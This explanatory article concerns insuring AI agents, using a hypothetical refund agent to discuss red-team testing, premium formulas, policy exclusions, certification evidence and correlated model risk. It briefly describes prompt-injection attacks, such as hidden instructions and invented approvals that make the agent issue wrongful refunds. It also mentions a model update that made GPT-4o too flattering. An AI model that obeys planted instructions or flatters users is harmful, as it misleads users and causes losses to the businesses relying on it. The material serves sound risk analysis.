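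Reading the live settings would solve that problem, and software could do it more than once a year. It still wouldn't show how often the agent pays the wrong person, so the authors want performance tests. They recommend four kinds:

- **Benchmarks** give different systems the same tasks, which makes comparison easy but may not resemble the shop's work.
- **Performance evaluations** estimate how often this agent fails at its own job under ordinary conditions.
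- **Red teaming** helps the insurer estimate how bad a loss could be.
- **Chaos testing** introduces a fault, such as a false delivery date from the order lookup, to see whether the rest of the system contains it.

The main argument for testing is that industry averages hide differences between agents, even those built on the same model. Tests also examine the current agent, whereas claims records describe earlier ones.

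Underwriters may need this evidence more than they realise. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The comparison is loose, because a company could manage AI risk adequately without having a mature way of governing agents.

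### A $200,000 planning figure

Trout and colleagues propose this outline of a pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident, exposure is the amount of use, and probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. The other three factors adjust for the agent's features, its industry, and the risk that many customers will claim at once.

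The first three factors are enough for a rough estimate of the refund agent's losses from attack. Suppose the shop expects 2,000 hostile messages a year. After 300 failed attacks, the red team's upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. The payment server enforces a cap of $10,000 a day, so assume that each successful attack costs that much. The result is

2,000 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $200,000 a year.

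| Evidence | What the insurer could work out |
|---|---|
| The configuration alone | The agent can refund at most $3.65 million a year (365 × $10,000) |
| The attack tests and message count | About 20 successful attacks a year at the upper bound, at an unknown cost |
| All of it together | A planning figure of $200,000 a year |

The cap comes from the configuration and the rate comes from testing, but the number of hostile messages has to come from the shop's records or the insurer's experience. If the shop received 10,000 hostile messages a year, the planning figure would be $1 million.

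The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Similar attacks:** Real attacks resemble the tested ones, and each has the same independent chance of success.
- **One day's loss per success:** The attacker takes the full $10,000, and the shop stops the attack before the cap resets.
- **No changes:** The agent, its limits and the number of hostile messages stay the same all year.
- **Refunds only:** The figure leaves out leaked records, lawsuits and customers whom the agent wrongly refuses.

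The figure could be far too high. If the 20 successful attackers each took one $60 refund, the loss would be $1,200. The true success rate may also be well below 1%. Successful attacks on the same day would share one cap, but with about 20 a year, this would lower the figure by only about 3%.

It could also be too low, because attackers who share a working method don't act independently. One attack repeated every day for a month would cost $300,000.

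The $200,000 is therefore not a price. The formula would give $250,000 if the insurer set its three adjustments to 1 and wanted a 20% profit margin. But the insurer would rather use its best estimate of the loss than an upper bound, and the formula leaves out running costs. The price also depends on how much of each loss the shop agrees to pay.

The figure is more useful for comparing precautions. If the shop halved its limit to 25 refunds a day, the figure would fall to $100,000. The red team would need about 600 failed attacks instead of 300 to achieve the same reduction by testing. The lower limit is cheaper, though it might delay valid refunds on busy days.

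An insurer could reward this kind of limit with a discount. Trout and colleagues argue that a safeguard with a firm guarantee should earn a bigger discount than a filter that an inventive attacker can get around. They report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

### After the policy starts

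Trout and colleagues recommend repeating technical tests about once a quarter and auditing all the controls once a year. Later, model developers and cloud companies could send insurers data on which model a customer uses, whether its filters are on and which tools its agent calls. An insurer could then charge by use, as some car insurers do. Customers would have to accept that their insurer can see a good deal of their business.

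Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

After a claim, the insurer has to establish what happened and whether the policy covers it. Suppose the shop's policy excludes errors that originate in the underlying model. After a wrongful refund, the claims adjuster might run the same input through the model without the shop's instructions and tools. If the error recurred, that would suggest the model caused it, but a single rerun would be weak evidence because the model's output varies from run to run.

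This also requires good logs. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* identifies thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour as the central difficulty in insuring agents. The refund agent's log omits approvals, and a preflight assessment before the policy began would have found this gap while the shop could still fix it.

Trout and colleagues note that in cyber insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented security certificate can lead to a dispute over whether a claim is covered. If insurance for AI agents worked the same way, a shop that invalidated its certificate by changing its email tool might also lose its cover. The policy should therefore state which changes the shop must report and whether cover continues during reassessment.

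### Exclusions and new policies

Many existing policies cover losses from agents only because they never mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they did not account for agents when they priced it. Some now exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. One form excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include most agents. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes about how far such exclusions reach.

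Suppose the refund agent wrongly accuses a customer of fraud in an email that others read, and the customer sues for defamation. A general liability policy might otherwise cover the claim, but an insurer using this form could refuse it.

Cyber insurers are generally clarifying how existing cover applies to AI and adding few exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The harder cases have no conventional attacker, such as when an agent misuses access that its owner deliberately gave it. Many cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, so they may not cover such cases.

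Erin Kenneally, the founder of a company that aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, is more pessimistic. She argues that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought AI cover (reported in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). These accounts are compatible, because a company can lose cover under one policy and keep it under another.

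New policies are filling some of the gap. In April, Cowbell (2026) launched a US cyber policy for companies with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. It expressly covers AI incidents, with limits of up to $10 million. Trout and colleagues report that the highest limits on standalone AI policies were about $50 million in July, which they consider far too little for the largest companies. That amount would be more than enough to cover the refund agent's direct losses.

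In November, Cowbell added a separate policy for smaller US businesses that use agents (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). Its triggers include an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or failing to stay within established controls (Bacudo, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, 2026). Applying these triggers requires knowing what authority and controls the agent had on the day of the loss, which a dated preflight report could help prove.

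If the refund agent paid $140 without approval, it would have broken a documented rule. A wrongful $60 refund caused by a hidden instruction would not break that rule, because the agent is allowed to make payments of that size. To claim for that refund, the shop would probably have to rely on another of the policy's triggers, which covers manipulation by an attacker.

Insurers that specialise in agents want evidence from tests as well. Mount's founders say on Y Combinator's site that it scans and red-teams a customer's agent workflow. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's prices reflect how safe a system is. Neither company appears to have published claims data showing that agents with better test results cause smaller losses.

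### Do certified companies make fewer claims?

Older certification schemes have more data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reported that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. However, well-run companies may be more likely to adopt the controls, and they would probably have made fewer claims anyway.

Certified companies could make far fewer claims simply because careful companies are more likely to be certified. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful companies make 1 claim per 100 companies each year and careless ones make 5. Suppose too that 80% of certified companies are careful, compared with 20% of uncertified ones. Certified companies would then make 1.8 claims per 100 and uncertified companies 4.2. That is a 57% difference, even if certification itself had no effect.

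Researchers could measure the effect of certification by offering free certificates to a random half of a group of similar companies. Without such a trial, they could at least compare certified and uncertified companies of the same size and industry that have similar past claims.

An insurer may not need to know why certified companies make fewer claims, because a certificate that only identifies careful customers still helps it set prices. A regulator who wants to reduce harm should find out whether certification itself makes companies safer. The certificate could become less useful for setting prices if governments made it compulsory, because careless companies would then get it too.

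Trout and colleagues argue that good underwriting and security advice reduce cyber claims. They compare insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums spent on claims and related costs. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%. The gap between that quarter and the one with the highest ratios grew from 53 to 74 percentage points in 2020, during a surge in ransomware.

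This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison sorts insurers by their loss ratios, so the best quarter has lower ratios by definition. Each quarter contains only five groups, so a few large claims could change its results substantially. An insurer can also lower its ratio by charging higher premiums.

The study also cites a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have helped customers improve their security or chosen safer customers. The study acknowledges that many scholars doubt cyber insurers improve security much, partly because insurance can encourage criminals to demand ransoms.

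Results for cyber controls may not apply to agents either. Hinton reports Kenneally's claim that in more than nine out of ten AI incidents, standard cyber controls did not help. Her company sells an alternative, but the claim is plausible for the refund agent, since a firewall would not stop a customer from inventing an approval.

### Electrical safety and anaesthesia

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which insurers founded in 1894, is a more encouraging precedent. It tests electrical products against its standards, and many insurers and retailers look for its mark. In 1996 it published a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit, and the US electrical code began to require the device in 1999. Trout and colleagues cite government engineers' estimate that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure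 fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

Wiring and appliances also changed, so the device does not explain all of that fall. UL's method also doesn't transfer directly to agents. A manufacturer can sell thousands of copies of a tested device, which then stay much the same for years, but a shop can change its agent in minutes. The refund agent's closest equivalent to such a device is the payment cap.

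Insurance claims can help improve a safety standard, as they did in anaesthesia. US malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential records of past claims to develop safer practices, and insurers gave discounts of 15–25% to anaesthetists who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say many experts consider the project a major cause of this decline. Insurers of AI agents could also pool their claims, though they have few so far.

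### One model, many claims

Insurance works best when policyholders' losses are independent, because a bad year for one is usually an ordinary year for the rest. Losses from AI agents may not be independent. Trout and colleagues report that three model developers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault at one developer could affect thousands of policyholders. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering, then withdrew the update about a week later. A similar change might make many refund agents too willing to accept customers' excuses.

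Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 2% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. The insurer should expect to pay $2 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, at most 31 shops will claim in at least 99 years out of 100, so $3.1 million will cover almost any year. If every shop uses the same model and one fault would hit them all, the average is still $2 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 98 years out of 100 and $100 million in each of the other two.

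Preflight assessments could help insurers manage this danger, because each inventory lists the agent's model and packages. An insurer could count how many customers use the same ones and limit its business accordingly. Caps outside the model also help. If all 1,000 shops had the refund agent's cap, their combined refund losses could not exceed $10 million a day.

Some companies keep a model from another developer as a backup, which reduces losses when their main model is unavailable. The backup may respond differently to attacks, so their test results and certificates should cover both models.

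Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are also discussing exclusions for losses that one model causes at many companies. Such exclusions protect the insurer but leave the shop uninsured against a serious risk it cannot control. A buyer should check for them before treating an insured agent as a safer choice.

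### Claims data that goes out of date

Insurers normally set more accurate prices as claims accumulate. According to Trout and colleagues, claims data can take a year or more to influence underwriting, while the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims may come from agents that did much simpler work. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes on each task, but they may also handle larger sums.

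Some of this data goes out of date faster than the rest. The cost of notifying customers about a data leak depends little on which model caused it, so an insurer can estimate severity from old claims, including those that had nothing to do with AI. The frequency of leaks depends heavily on the model and its safeguards, so an insurer needs recent tests to estimate it. An insurer could also sell six-month policies, or reprice the policy whenever the shop changes its model.
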